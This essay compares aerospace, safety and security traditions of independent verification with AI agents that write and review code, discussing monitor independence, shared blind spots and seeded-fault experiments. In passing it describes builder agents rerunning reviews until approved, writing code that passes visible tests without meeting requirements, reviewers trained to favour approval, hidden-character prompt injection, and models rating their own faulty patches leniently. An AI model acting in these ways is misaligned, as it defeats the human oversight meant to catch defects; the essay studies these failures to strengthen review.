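# Independent checking before AI: what aerospace, safety and security assurance offer to agentic software review

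## What independent checking means and how agents now review software

In independent checking, someone other than the author examines work before anyone relies on it. Aerospace, safety-critical engineering and computer security all built procedures around it because authors overlook their own errors and sometimes have reasons to hide them. Most software teams use a lighter form called code review, in which one programmer reads another's change before it enters the shared code.

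AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running tests. At some companies they now write most of the code, and they have begun to review it too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentage. Whether such a review counts as independent depends on what might go wrong, and aerospace, safety and security assurance use independent checking to guard against several different dangers.

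### Basic terms

Suppose the owner of a web shop asks for free postage on orders over €50. *Verification* is checking that a product meets its specification. In this case, it means checking that the shop charges no postage on a basket of €50.01 and the usual rate on one of €50.00. *Validation* is checking that the product, and so its specification, serves the need behind it. The owner may have meant €50 after discounts. Comparing the code with the written rule will not reveal that, but showing her the totals for a few real baskets probably will.

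A *review* is an examination of the code by reading it. A colleague might notice, for example, that the code grants free postage on "at least €50". A *test* runs the software on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one, such as normal postage for a basket of exactly €50. The *oracle* is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. For postage rates, it could be the carrier's price list. A programmer may instead run the shop's own calculator and copy its answer into the test as the expected value. The program is then its own oracle, and the test passes even if the calculator is wrong.

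*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the evidence for it. If the owner hears only that all tests passed, she has little assurance that the shop charges postage correctly. She has more if she can see which baskets the programmer tried and where the expected prices came from.

### One change, from request to merge

Stripe's *Minions*, which InfoQ (2026) covered in March, describes the payments company's in-house coding agents step by step. A task usually starts when an engineer tags the agent in a chat thread, which gives it the whole discussion, including any links. The *builder agent* (the AI agent that writes or changes the software) then works on an isolated machine that cannot reach the internet or live payment systems. Fixed code outside the model's control handles the steps that Stripe wants to happen every time, such as running linters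 (programs that flag suspect code without executing it).

When the agent submits its work, Stripe's continuous integration system, which builds and tests each proposed change, selects relevant tests from more than three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the agent gets one more attempt. Stripe stops after two rounds because further ones take time and money for diminishing returns. The agent then prepares a pull request, a packaged proposal to change the shared code. The engineer who set the task checks it and, if satisfied, asks a second engineer to review it. By the second instalment of Stripe's *Minions*, the company was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that were written entirely by agents and reviewed by people.

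Other companies put an AI *reviewer agent* between the tests and the human. It examines the builder agent's work and reports defects or a verdict. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven reviewer agents working in parallel on one change, each with a speciality such as security or performance. They grade each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinating agent merges duplicates, discards findings it judges speculative, and reads the source code when it is unsure.

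The coordinator's verdict goes to the *merge gate*, the point at which a change enters the shared code or is stopped. GitLab (2026), which runs a platform for hosting and shipping code, tells its customers that comments alone do not decide whether a change may merge. Cloudflare's system blocks a change with a critical finding but approves an otherwise clean change with a single warning, because Cloudflare deliberately set the rules to favor approval. The system reviewed 48,095 changes in its first 30 days.

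Human approval used to be the last step in review, and in 2026 several companies made it conditional. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published in March, introduced reviewer agents that could comment on a pull request, but approving it was "still a human call". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced agents that review changes, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own work. A product manager asked an agent whether anyone was fixing a misleading documentation page. The agent wrote the correction, the reviewer agents found nothing to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, the approval agent approved it, and the change merged that evening. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI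 agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that, with the right settings, a change can go from pull request to merged code without human involvement.

Other companies besides Anthropic also use AI to review code. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an open-source system related to Meta's internal one. It lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company uses a language model to sort changes by risk. Low-risk changes, such as styling and documentation, merge with an agent's approval, but a person always reviews changes to payments, authentication or security.

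Vercel also counted reverts, and found none among 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two among 513 that a human reviewed. That is decent evidence about styling and documentation, but it says little about payments, which Vercel kept out of the experiment. Reverts also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Intercom, a customer-service software company, reports a larger difference in *AI is approving our pull requests*. Its teams reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. However, Intercom doesn't break these figures down by size or difficulty, and the agents may have received the easier work.

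### What the steps may share

One model can fill every role in such a pipeline before the human's. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that set out to build an internal product with no hand-written code. Its agent, Codex, wrote the application, the tests, the test system's configuration and the review comments. The team instructed Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other agents and repeat the process until every agent reviewer approved. Humans could review a pull request but did not have to, few gates could block a merge, and the agents often merged their own work. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much, correcting mistakes takes little effort and waiting delays a lot of work, though he adds that the arrangement would be irresponsible at lower volumes. His argument depends on mistakes being easy to correct, which is true of a broken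 page in an internal tool but not of charging thousands of customers twice.

Reviewers can run on different models and still share a context, which is the text a model works from, such as instructions, files and earlier conversation. Cloudflare runs its reviewers in separate sessions and on different models, which it chose by the difficulty of each job. But they all read one shared file about the change, drawn from the coordinator's instructions, because giving each reviewer its own copy would have multiplied the cost. A misunderstanding in the author's description of the change can therefore reach every reviewer through that file. Intercom calls its reviewing sub-agents independent, but it means that each has its own sub-job, such as checking logic or checking that the change matches its description.

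Steps may also share an owner, the person or team that controls them. Under Claude Ship, a team writes its own approval policy and keeps it in the same repository as the code. According to *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026), the team can also decide whether the author of a change counts towards the required human approvals. The software company Ona divides ownership more strictly. According to Stark, a platform team owns the tool that classifies changes, the head of product design and engineering must approve any edit to the reviewer's instructions, and swapping the model counts as a material change of policy.

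Research prototypes are organized much like the commercial pipelines. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development and found that the dominant design divides the work among a planner, an executor and a reviewer. Only 13 of the studies took place in industry. Most of the academic studies of coding and maintenance relied on running tests to establish that the agent's output was correct, so the value of that check depends on who wrote the tests and how they understood the task.

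### The payment that charges twice

In a hypothetical example, a company asks a builder agent to ensure that a retried payment never charges the customer twice. Retries are common. A phone may lose its connection after the customer presses "pay", so no confirmation arrives and the customer or the app sends the request again. The usual fix is a retry key (programmers call it an "idempotency key"), a label that stays the same for every attempt at one payment. The server stores each key it has processed. When a request arrives with a stored key, the server returns the earlier result without charging the customer again.

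The agent builds the key from the order number and the login session ID. It should have used the user ID instead of the session ID. In the example below, user U pays for order 17.

| Event | Key as built (session and order) | Key as needed (user and order) |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, in session A | A-17 is new: charge | U-17 is new: charge |
| Connection drops; retry in session A | A-17 is stored: no charge | U-17 is stored: no charge |
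| Session expires; user logs in again and retries in session B | B-17 is new: **second charge** | U-17 is stored: no charge |

The agent also writes the tests, which log in, pay, send the payment again and confirm that the server charged once. These cover the first two rows of the table but not the third, because the agent took "retry" to mean a retry within one session in both the code and the tests. Every test passes, and a reviewer agent that reads the code alongside the first agent's explanation and tests finds them consistent.

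Sharma and Garrote, in *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, report from their work at Salesforce that when one agent writes both code and tests, the tests generally repeat the agent's misunderstandings of the problem. One of their remedies is mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately damages the code, say by flipping a comparison or deleting a line, and records whether any test then fails. This exposes tests that check nothing. It would probably not catch the payment error, though, because the tool starts from code that already contains the wrong idea of a retry. If the tool deletes the lookup of stored keys, the agent's test fails as it should, and the test suite scores well despite the error.

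The change is also unlikely to look alarming, because the whole error can be in one line. Under Cloudflare's published thresholds, a change of ten lines or fewer goes to the coordinator and one general reviewer, unless it touches a file the system classes as security-sensitive. Vercel's rules would send any payment change to a human, but that person would still have to think of the expired session.

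The bank's record is a better oracle because it lies outside the agent's work, and it should show one charge for each order whatever happened in between. The code fails verification against the company's original request but passes against a plan in which the agent has written "one charge per order and session". In that case, only validation can find the fault.

### Five threats

In aerospace, safety and security assurance, "independent" has different meanings because checks guard against different threats. For example, an outside auditor does not report to the author's manager, but can still adopt the author's misunderstanding by reading only the author's explanation.

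The payment example shows an *honest blind spot*, where the builder means well but has misunderstood something. A useful checker must therefore form its own understanding from the original request. GitLab warns that a reviewer agent with the author's assumptions tends to miss the same cases, and recommends a separate model, or at least a separate session without access to the author's reasoning.

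*Pressure on the checker* can let a problem through even when the checker understands it. A reviewer may notice the session identifier but approve the change anyway, because the release is due tonight and the person waiting for it sets her workload. Independence from this pressure means that the people who want the change released do not control the checker's time, scope or budget, which is why verification standards treat managerial and financial independence separately from technical independence. Vercel found that its engineers had approved more than half of pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes, and Intercom feared the same rubber-stamping as agents filled the review queue. A reviewer agent does not tire, but a team under pressure can choose settings that make its review less thorough. Claude Ship's customers choose a quick, standard or deep review and can cap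 monthly spending, and they are not required to give that choice to anyone outside the team rushing to release.

*Coincident failure* occurs when two checks miss the same defect, even if they have had no contact. Here "independent" has its statistical meaning, that a miss by one reviewer does not change the chance of a miss by the other. If two independent reviewers each miss one defect in ten, one in a hundred will get past both. If they always miss the same defects, one in ten will get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two models trained on similar public code might both accept a session-based key as normal practice.

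Suppose instead that a *dishonest insider* wants the double charge, perhaps to divert the refunds. A second opinion does not help if the insider can approve the change alone, so independence depends on who holds which permissions. Anthropic advises teams to require approval from the human owners of each part of the code, to keep those owners' credentials away from agents, and to cancel an approval when new commits arrive, so that an author cannot get a harmless version approved and then alter it. Attackers can also manipulate an agent. They have used invisible characters to hide instructions to language models, so Vercel strips these characters from proposed changes before its classifier reads them.

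The last threat is a *faulty or bypassed check*. The reviewer may be competent, honest and free of pressure, but the tool it depends on may be broken, or the change may reach customers by another route. A check is independent in this sense if the work being checked cannot disable or alter it. OpenAI's arrangement is weak here because Codex wrote the configuration of the system that tested its code. Cloudflare deliberately lets a human reviewer force approval, whatever the agents found, by commenting "break glass". Engineers did this 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of changes, and Cloudflare records each use. If one of those changes had contained the payment error, the error would have gone through even if a reviewer agent had caught it.

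## Technical, managerial and financial independence in verification and validation

On large engineering projects, a separate team often verifies and validates the software while the developers are still writing it. Engineers call this independent verification and validation (IV&V). In the early 1990s, a committee of the US National Research Council studied how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's flight software. Its report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and divided it into three kinds: technical, managerial and financial.

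The engineering association IEEE uses the same division in its verification standard, IEEE 1012. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, came out in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The IEEE definitions below come from the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005), and the wording may have changed in the three revisions since. The NASA software assurance standard reproduced in NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* defines the three kinds of independence in much the same way.

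### What each kind prevents

*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in building the software and form their understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. It guards against errors that developers miss in good faith. In the payment example, a technically independent reviewer would start from the company's request and list the ways a customer might retry a payment, perhaps including a retry after the session has expired.

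Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, describes how NASA's checkers formed their own understanding of a Space Station specification. The specification described, in long English sentences full of "and" and "or", how a controller should recover from errors on the station's main communications link. The checkers rewrote the sentences as a table of conditions, turned the table into a formal model and ran a tool that looks for contradictions. They found combinations of conditions for which the specification prescribed more than one recovery action. The software would work only if it ran its tests in the order the requirements happened to appear, which nobody had documented.

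Technical independence also covers tools. If the developers and the checkers of the payment system both use a test server on which sessions never expire, neither team can observe the second charge, however differently they think. The National Research Council therefore wanted checkers to have their own test and analysis tools. It accepted that they would sometimes have to share compilers, simulators or test platforms where building a second version would be impractical. The checkers should then run extra qualification tests on the shared tools to make sure the tools do not hide errors in the software. IEEE has the same rule but exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, for which it considers checking the input data more important. A language model used by both builder and reviewer is also a shared tool, and a model released last month does not have the long history of use that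 the exemption requires.

*Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation from those that develop the software and manage the programme. The checkers choose which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. The National Research Council recommended that they report their findings to the developers and management at the same time, and under IEEE rules they do not need the developers' prior approval. These rules stop a manager from steering the checkers away from a weak component or holding back a bad result until after the launch.

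*Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a late project can spend the checkers' money on finishing the code, leaving part of the software unchecked even though nobody forbade checking it. The checkers need not control the budget themselves; NASA asks only that they have enough money to complete the work and that nobody uses funding to pressure them. The National Research Council thought checking should expand when changes are large, deadlines are close and errors would have serious consequences, but noted that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut it.

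A checker can have one kind of independence without another. At the time of the 1993 report, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director rather than the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme partly funded its work in this area, so the committee concluded that it lacked financial independence.

### Four ways to organise the checkers

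The committee described four common forms of IV&V. The table shows the committee's judgements beside the ratings in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, which grades each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal. A "prime integrator" is the organisation that manages development of the whole system, including hardware.

| Form | Who checks | What it gives up, according to the National Research Council | IEEE's rating (technical, managerial, financial) |
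|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation that reports to a part of the customer not developing the software | Nothing | Rigorous, rigorous, rigorous |
| Modified | A separate company under the same prime integrator as the developers | Some technical and managerial independence, because direction and funding come from the same place as the developers' | Rigorous, conditional, rigorous |
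| Internal | A team in the developer's own company, under a different level of management | True managerial and financial independence, as the customer sees it, and some technical independence | Conditional, conditional, conditional |
| Embedded | A team that works beside the developers and reports to the same managers | All three | Minimal, minimal, minimal |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. NASA combined the modified and internal forms for the Shuttle. Two outside contractors reported to NASA at the same level as the development companies, which also had their own checking teams. At IBM, for example, the checkers reported to a different part of the company from the programmers.

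The National Research Council committee saw common funding as a weakness of the modified form, while IEEE considers the checkers financially independent because they have a separate budget. The committee's view seems safer, since a separate budget protects the checkers only if the prime integrator cannot move money out of it when development runs late.

The weaker forms of independence have advantages. An internal team already knows the system, which saves time and money. An embedded team attends the developers' meetings and can report a problem the same day, although the National Research Council warned that such a team may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. IEEE adds a fifth form, called integrated, which is meant to provide feedback as quickly as an embedded team does, but without its dependence. The checkers work side by side with the developers and so lose some technical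 independence, but they have their own management and budget.

### Distance and delay

Independence can also delay the findings of checking. US Air Force representatives told the National Research Council committee that IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that the mere presence of a capable team encouraged developers to work more carefully. But they also said that the farther the checkers were from daily development, the later their findings reached the people who could use them. The council gives no measurements of these effects.

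Easterbrook shows how such delays arise. Checkers need early drafts because errors found early are easier to fix, but a draft may change while they are analysing it. In the Space Station case, the checkers were about to compare the recovery rules with the ways the hardware could fail when they learned that the developers were rewriting that section, so they stopped and waited. Disputes took even longer, since the checkers could take a rejected finding to successively higher levels of management, with a possible delay of several months at each.

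Reviewer agents should reduce the first kind of delay. An agent can start reviewing a change as soon as the builder submits it, whoever manages the agent, and can repeat the review when the code changes. But when the builder disputes a finding, a person still has to decide whether to hold the release.

### NASA's programme and the evidence for it

NASA set up its IV&V programme in 1993, following recommendations by the National Research Council and by the presidential commission on the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. Software did not cause that accident. According to Easterbrook, the commission's relevant finding for software was that a lack of independent oversight had allowed NASA to accept risks under schedule pressure.

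The programme is compulsory only for some projects. *SWE-141*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, gives the rule as it stood in revision D of the agency's software requirements. IV&V is mandatory for "Category 1" projects, which include human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime and those that carry significant radioactive material. "Category 2" projects, which are mostly cheaper, also need it if their payload is in one of the two classes for which NASA tolerates the least risk. The head of a mission directorate can add other projects. If NASA's IV&V budget cannot cover a project that meets the criteria, the project must pay for the service itself or obtain a waiver.

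NASA's own facility in West Virginia does the checking unless the agency approves another provider. That provider cannot belong to a company associated with the developer or have any actual or perceived conflict of interest. When NASA lets the developer choose and hire an outside checker, the agency worries that it may not hear about the findings, because the checker's contract is with the developer. NASA can then appoint a surveillance team, which attends meetings, reads the checker's plans and confirms that the findings reach the people who decide whether to accept the risk.

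There is fairly little published evidence of the programme's value. Easterbrook, who worked at the facility, estimated that IV&V for Shuttle software cost about $3.2 million a year, compared with around $700 million for each mission and $2 billion to replace a shuttle. Preventing a single loss would therefore pay for about 600 years of checking. The programme is worth its cost if it has even a small chance of preventing a loss, but these figures don't show that it ever prevented one.

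A few older studies counted the problems that checkers found and estimated what later discovery would have cost. They appeared to show that IV&V pays for itself several times over, but Easterbrook considered their methods seriously flawed. Any such estimate is difficult because nobody knows which problems the developers would have found anyway. Counts alone are also hard to interpret because, as IEEE points out, a low number of reported problems may mean that the developers did well, the checkers did badly, or both.

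More recent figures have the same weakness. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is*, published in August 2026, credits one engineer with finding more than 70 issues that had a clear effect on missions, first in Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, and later in the SR-1 Freedom spacecraft. It is an admiring profile of an award winner and includes no estimate of how many issues the developers would have missed or what they would have cost.

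### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. They acted on the regulator's behalf, but Boeing paid and managed them. In the terms of the 1993 report, this arrangement was close to internal IV&V.

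In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. It documented several cases in which these employees had failed to alert the FAA to possible safety or certification problems. People inside Boeing already had the information but did not pass it on, so a fresh viewpoint would not have solved the problem. Managerial independence addresses it by sending findings to the developer and the responsible authority at the same time.

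The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's urging. Having a different employer is therefore not enough to make checkers independent if the manufacturer can influence their superiors. The inquiry also shows that competent checkers may fail to pass on a problem when they work for the company that has to fix it. Independent checkers still might not have prevented the crashes, which had other causes too, including a design that relied on a single sensor and optimistic assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

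### Redefining the three kinds for agents

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt IEEE's three kinds of independence to software that agents write. Under their version of *technical independence*, the reviewer agent does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or work products (context independence), and it may run on a different model (model independence). *Managerial independence* means that the builder's control loop, the program that determines what its agents do next, does not start, configure or stop the reviewer. Sion and April replace financial independence with *incentive independence*, which means that the reviewer's objective does not depend on the builder's success.

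Sion and April also separate checking from repair. The reviewer may send the builder an input that makes the program fail, but not a fix or the test itself. NASA's checkers followed a similar rule. Easterbrook explains that they never gave developers their own versions of a specification to replace the original, because the checkers might be drawn into development and lose their independence when they next examined the same component. Claude Ship's agents, by contrast, can review a change, fix it and approve it. Under Sion and April's rule, an agent that writes a fix becomes a second builder, so a different agent should review the result.

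Their experiment, on three small services, tests only technical independence, so the case for the other two kinds rests on argument and on earlier experience with human teams. The argument about incentives is good, but dropping the budget is probably a mistake. A reviewer agent's budget limits the text it may process, the time it may take and the number of tests it may run. If the team that wants the release sets this budget, as it can with Claude Ship's spending cap, it can cut a review short, much as managers of a late project divert money from its checkers. Sion and April forbid the builder's control loop to stop the reviewer, but a manager could have the same effect by setting a low limit in advance. Agentic pipelines therefore need financial independence as well as incentive independence.

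### Three reviewers

Suppose first that the builder agent launches a reviewer agent and writes its instructions. OpenAI's Codex team worked in a similar way, with Codex requesting reviews from other agents until all of them approved. A reviewer running in a new session looks technically independent because it has never seen the builder's conversation, but the builder chooses what goes into that new session. In the payment example, the builder might ask the reviewer to confirm that a retry in the same session charges only once. That instruction passes the builder's misunderstanding on to the reviewer, so the reviewer loses its technical independence because it lacks managerial independence.

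The builder can also rerun the review until it gets an approval. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a particular faulty change one time in five. If the builder can run it five times and submit the most favourable verdict, and the runs err independently, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A builder instructed to repeat the review until approval gets these extra chances without any dishonesty whenever its edits between rounds leave the fault in place. It is better for the merge gate to start the review, with instructions and limits that the builder cannot edit, and to send every verdict to a responsible person as well as to the builder.

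A reviewer from the vendor of the builder's model is a harder case. If the customer's platform team launches and configures it, the reviewer has managerial independence in Sion and April's sense. It may also meet their definition of incentive independence, since its objective need not refer to the builder. But the vendor profits from both products. Every serious defect its reviewer reports reflects badly on its builder, although customers will eventually stop buying a reviewer that never finds anything.

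NASA bars checkers from companies associated with the developer and treats even a perceived conflict of interest as disqualifying, so its rule would exclude this reviewer whatever the vendor's motives. That is sensible for a spacecraft but may be excessive for an internal web page. The rule also does not guarantee a better reviewer. In Sion and April's experiment, a reviewer from another provider caught fewer faults than one using the builder's own model, perhaps because it was less capable. A customer can rely less on the vendor's good faith by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewer reports.

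The third reviewer earns a reward for every change that merges. This might happen if a company trains it on a record of merged changes and treats each merge as a success. Suppose that 10 of 100 changes are faulty. A reviewer that approves everything earns 100 points, while one that blocks nine of the faulty changes and approves the rest earns 91. Training would favour the careless reviewer. A new session and a configuration that the builder cannot change would not help, because the preference for approving changes is already part of the model.

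Rewarding the reviewer for each reported defect would create the opposite bias by teaching it to report trivial ones. Easterbrook warns that too many such reports swamp the developers and damage the checker's credibility. According to a 1989 NASA guidebook he quotes, the checker should have "no stake in the success or failure of the software". For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to reward correct verdicts on changes whose faults its trainers already know, and to penalize both false alarms and missed defects.

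### Where an agent differs from a salaried team

Managerial and financial independence protect reviewers whose careers could suffer if they report problems. An engineer who might lose a promotion for delaying a release will find it easier to report a defect under a different manager. An AI agent has no promotion to lose, and any inclination it has to approve comes mainly from its training and the text it is given, so moving it to another department changes only who writes its instructions. A customer who wants an AI reviewer with no incentive to approve has to ask the vendor how it trained the reviewer, or measure the reviewer's behaviour directly.

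A separate organisation also brings different people, with different training and experience. This was a safe assumption when the older standards were written, although teams that shared a corporate culture were already a concern. With agents, a company can create two departments with separate budgets and managers, then run copies of one model in both. The organisation chart would satisfy a classical IV&V contract, but both departments could have the same blind spots.

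Agents can be more independent than people in one respect. A programmer who helped design a system cannot forget the design when she checks it, which is why the standards require different staff. A company can start a reviewer agent with no record of the builder's work, and do so again for every change. Human checkers who stay with a project for years absorb the developers' assumptions, but they also learn where the system tends to fail. An agent that starts afresh lacks that knowledge unless someone supplies it, and whoever chooses what to supply can reintroduce the developers' assumptions.

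Human checkers can also pursue a finding after developers reject it. At NASA, they could take it past their own managers to the customer's managers, and eventually to safety panels inside and outside the agency. Even then, Easterbrook thought they needed an ally in the customer's organisation to be heard. A reviewer agent can usually raise findings only through the channels its pipeline provides, and its part ends when it returns a verdict. If the builder can mark a comment as resolved, nobody may pursue it. Someone outside the release team therefore has to receive the agent's unresolved findings and have the authority to delay the merge.

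Finally, the Air Force believed developers worked more carefully because they knew a capable team would examine the result. A builder agent that can see its reviewer's tests may instead write code that passes them without meeting the requirement behind them, so Sion and April keep the tests from the builder. In the payment example, a builder that learned of a test for one expired session could add a special case for it and still charge the customer twice when they retry from another phone.

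## Whether a fresh context or a different model makes a reviewer agent independent

The case for a separate reviewer agent assumes that some defects come from the builder misunderstanding the task, that a reviewer without that misunderstanding can notice them, and that a reviewer that never sees the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests will not pick up the misunderstanding. In the payment example, the builder mistakenly assumed that a retry always happens within one session.

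Any of the premises may be false in a given pipeline. The builder may interpret the task correctly and make a mistake elsewhere. The reviewer may miss the defect even if its context contains nothing about the builder's interpretation. It may also reach the same interpretation independently, for instance from the code, or because it is the same model and tends to interpret the same words in the same way. Because of this last possibility, some teams want the reviewer to have a different model as well as a fresh context.

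### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April registered two hypotheses before running their main study. They expected a reviewer in a fresh context to detect more faults than the builder's own tests. They also expected changing the model to affect detection, but did not predict whether it would help or hurt.

They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote the first, which handles documents and payments, themselves. Two models that took no other part in the study wrote the others, a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. Each service came with a correct reference program and a set of seeded faults, which are small deliberate edits that make the program wrong. The three services had 14, 17 and 15 faults respectively, 46 in all. With any one of these faults, the program passes the few tests that the builder can see but fails a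 hidden set.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. Reviewers in new sessions then wrote further tests. Some worked from the specification alone, some had the code as well, and some wrote tests from the specification before they saw the code. Sion and April tried this last arrangement with both Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5. They ran every condition five times on each service. A test was valid if the reference program passed it, and a fault counted as detected if at least one valid test failed on it.

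| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

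To test the first hypothesis, Sion and April compared the builder with the same-model reviewer that saw the specification first and the code later. The reviewer detected 11 faults more often than the builder, the builder detected one fault more often, and they tied on 34. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the two were equally good (p = 0.006, corrected for testing two hypotheses). On the two services that outside models wrote, the reviewer did better on seven faults and the builder on none, but all seven were in room booking. On the other service, equipment loans, the builder and all the same-model reviewers caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

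One of the seeded faults is nearly the same as the error in the payment example, because it ties the retry key to the login session instead of the user. Another does the same to the marker that tells the server which page of results to send next. Over five runs, the builder's tests had ten chances to catch these two faults and missed every time. The reviewer's tests caught them six times. This supports the second premise, although the reviewer still missed four.

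The study provides little evidence about the first premise, because the builder never misunderstood the specification. All 15 of its final programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. It tied the retry key to the user, as the specification required, but did not test this. The missing test matters if a later change breaks the code, but it is a different problem from a misreading. After a pilot, Sion and April had also revised the service's specification to spell out four subtle points, including the scope of the retry key. If a company asks only that retried payments never charge twice, it leaves that scope open, and the builder may choose the wrong one.

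The reviewer had advantages besides its fresh context. After writing its tests, it received up to six damaged versions of the program that the tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. The builder had no such second chance. The reviewer also typically used about 126,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) on top of the builder's work, so some of its lead may come from extra effort.

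GPT-5.5 detected 13 faults less often than the same-model reviewer and none more often. The study compares only one pair of models, so the difference may reflect their ability at this task rather than who made them. GPT-5.5 also used far fewer tokens, about 70,000. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a reviewer from another provider must be a better check.

### When the reviewer blocks correct code

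Sion and April also worked out what would happen if a merge gate blocked every program that failed one of these tests. Since all 15 programs were correct, every block would have been a mistake. The builder's own tests would not have blocked any of the programs.

| Reviewer's tests | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 | After rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, specification only | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, specification and code | 11 | 6 |
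| Same model, specification first, then code | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 4 | 0 |

Most of the blocks came from a defect in the harness, the program that ran the tests. The harness called every test function without arguments, so any test designed to run on a list of inputs crashed, even on the reference program. This explained 282 of the 323 reviewer tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They learned of the defect because a builder rejected the resulting complaints and named the cause. Rescoring the same evidence with these tests run properly slightly increased the reviewer's lead over the builder, to 11 faults against 0.

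Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the reviewers' tests were wrong, but when a program must pass every test, one wrong test can block it. If a suite has 100 tests and each has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. When Sion and April set aside all invalid tests, two blocks remained. Both came from tests that required the program to accept passwords with characters it could not encode, a case the specification leaves open.

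A team whose gate stops half of its correct changes will soon start overriding it. It would be better to send a failed test back to the builder, which may dispute it by citing the specification, and to let a person settle any dispute. Sion and April could not measure how many faulty programs such a gate would stop, because none reached it.

### When the mistake is in the specification

A payment feature at HireNimbus, which runs software for small service firms, shows how an incomplete statement of the task can cause a defect. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi, 2026) describes how one agent wrote the code from a written contract specifying the required behaviour. A second agent wrote tests from the same contract without seeing the code or the first agent's conversation. The server side passed all the tests on the second attempt.

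Two errors appeared later. Final invoices did not account for deposits that customers had paid outside the app's payment system and that staff had recorded by hand, and some discounts were not applied to the amount charged. The contract required the agents to take the price from the total on the quote and not recalculate it. It did not fully cover deposits or discounts, so both agents worked from the same incomplete information.

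The company had withheld the builder's context, as the third premise recommends, but this made no difference because the omission was in the one document both agents needed. Sengupta and colleagues call this kind of separation "not formal independence". In response, they added reviews of how a feature fits the rest of the business and a step to refine contracts. This is the company's own account of one feature, so it cannot show how common such errors are. It does suggest that the reviewer should receive the customer's original request as well as any specification derived from it.

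### Reviewing in the same conversation

The third premise has more support when the mistake is the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) asked models to write patches for real issues in open-source projects and to rate the patches for correctness. They compared each patch's rating in the conversation that produced it with its rating in a new conversation, where the user appeared to have supplied it. The projects' own tests determined which patches were correct.

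AUROC measures how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single answer. The main change was that the models gave their own faulty patches higher ratings.

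In a related test, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation. Letting models reason more did not reliably help.

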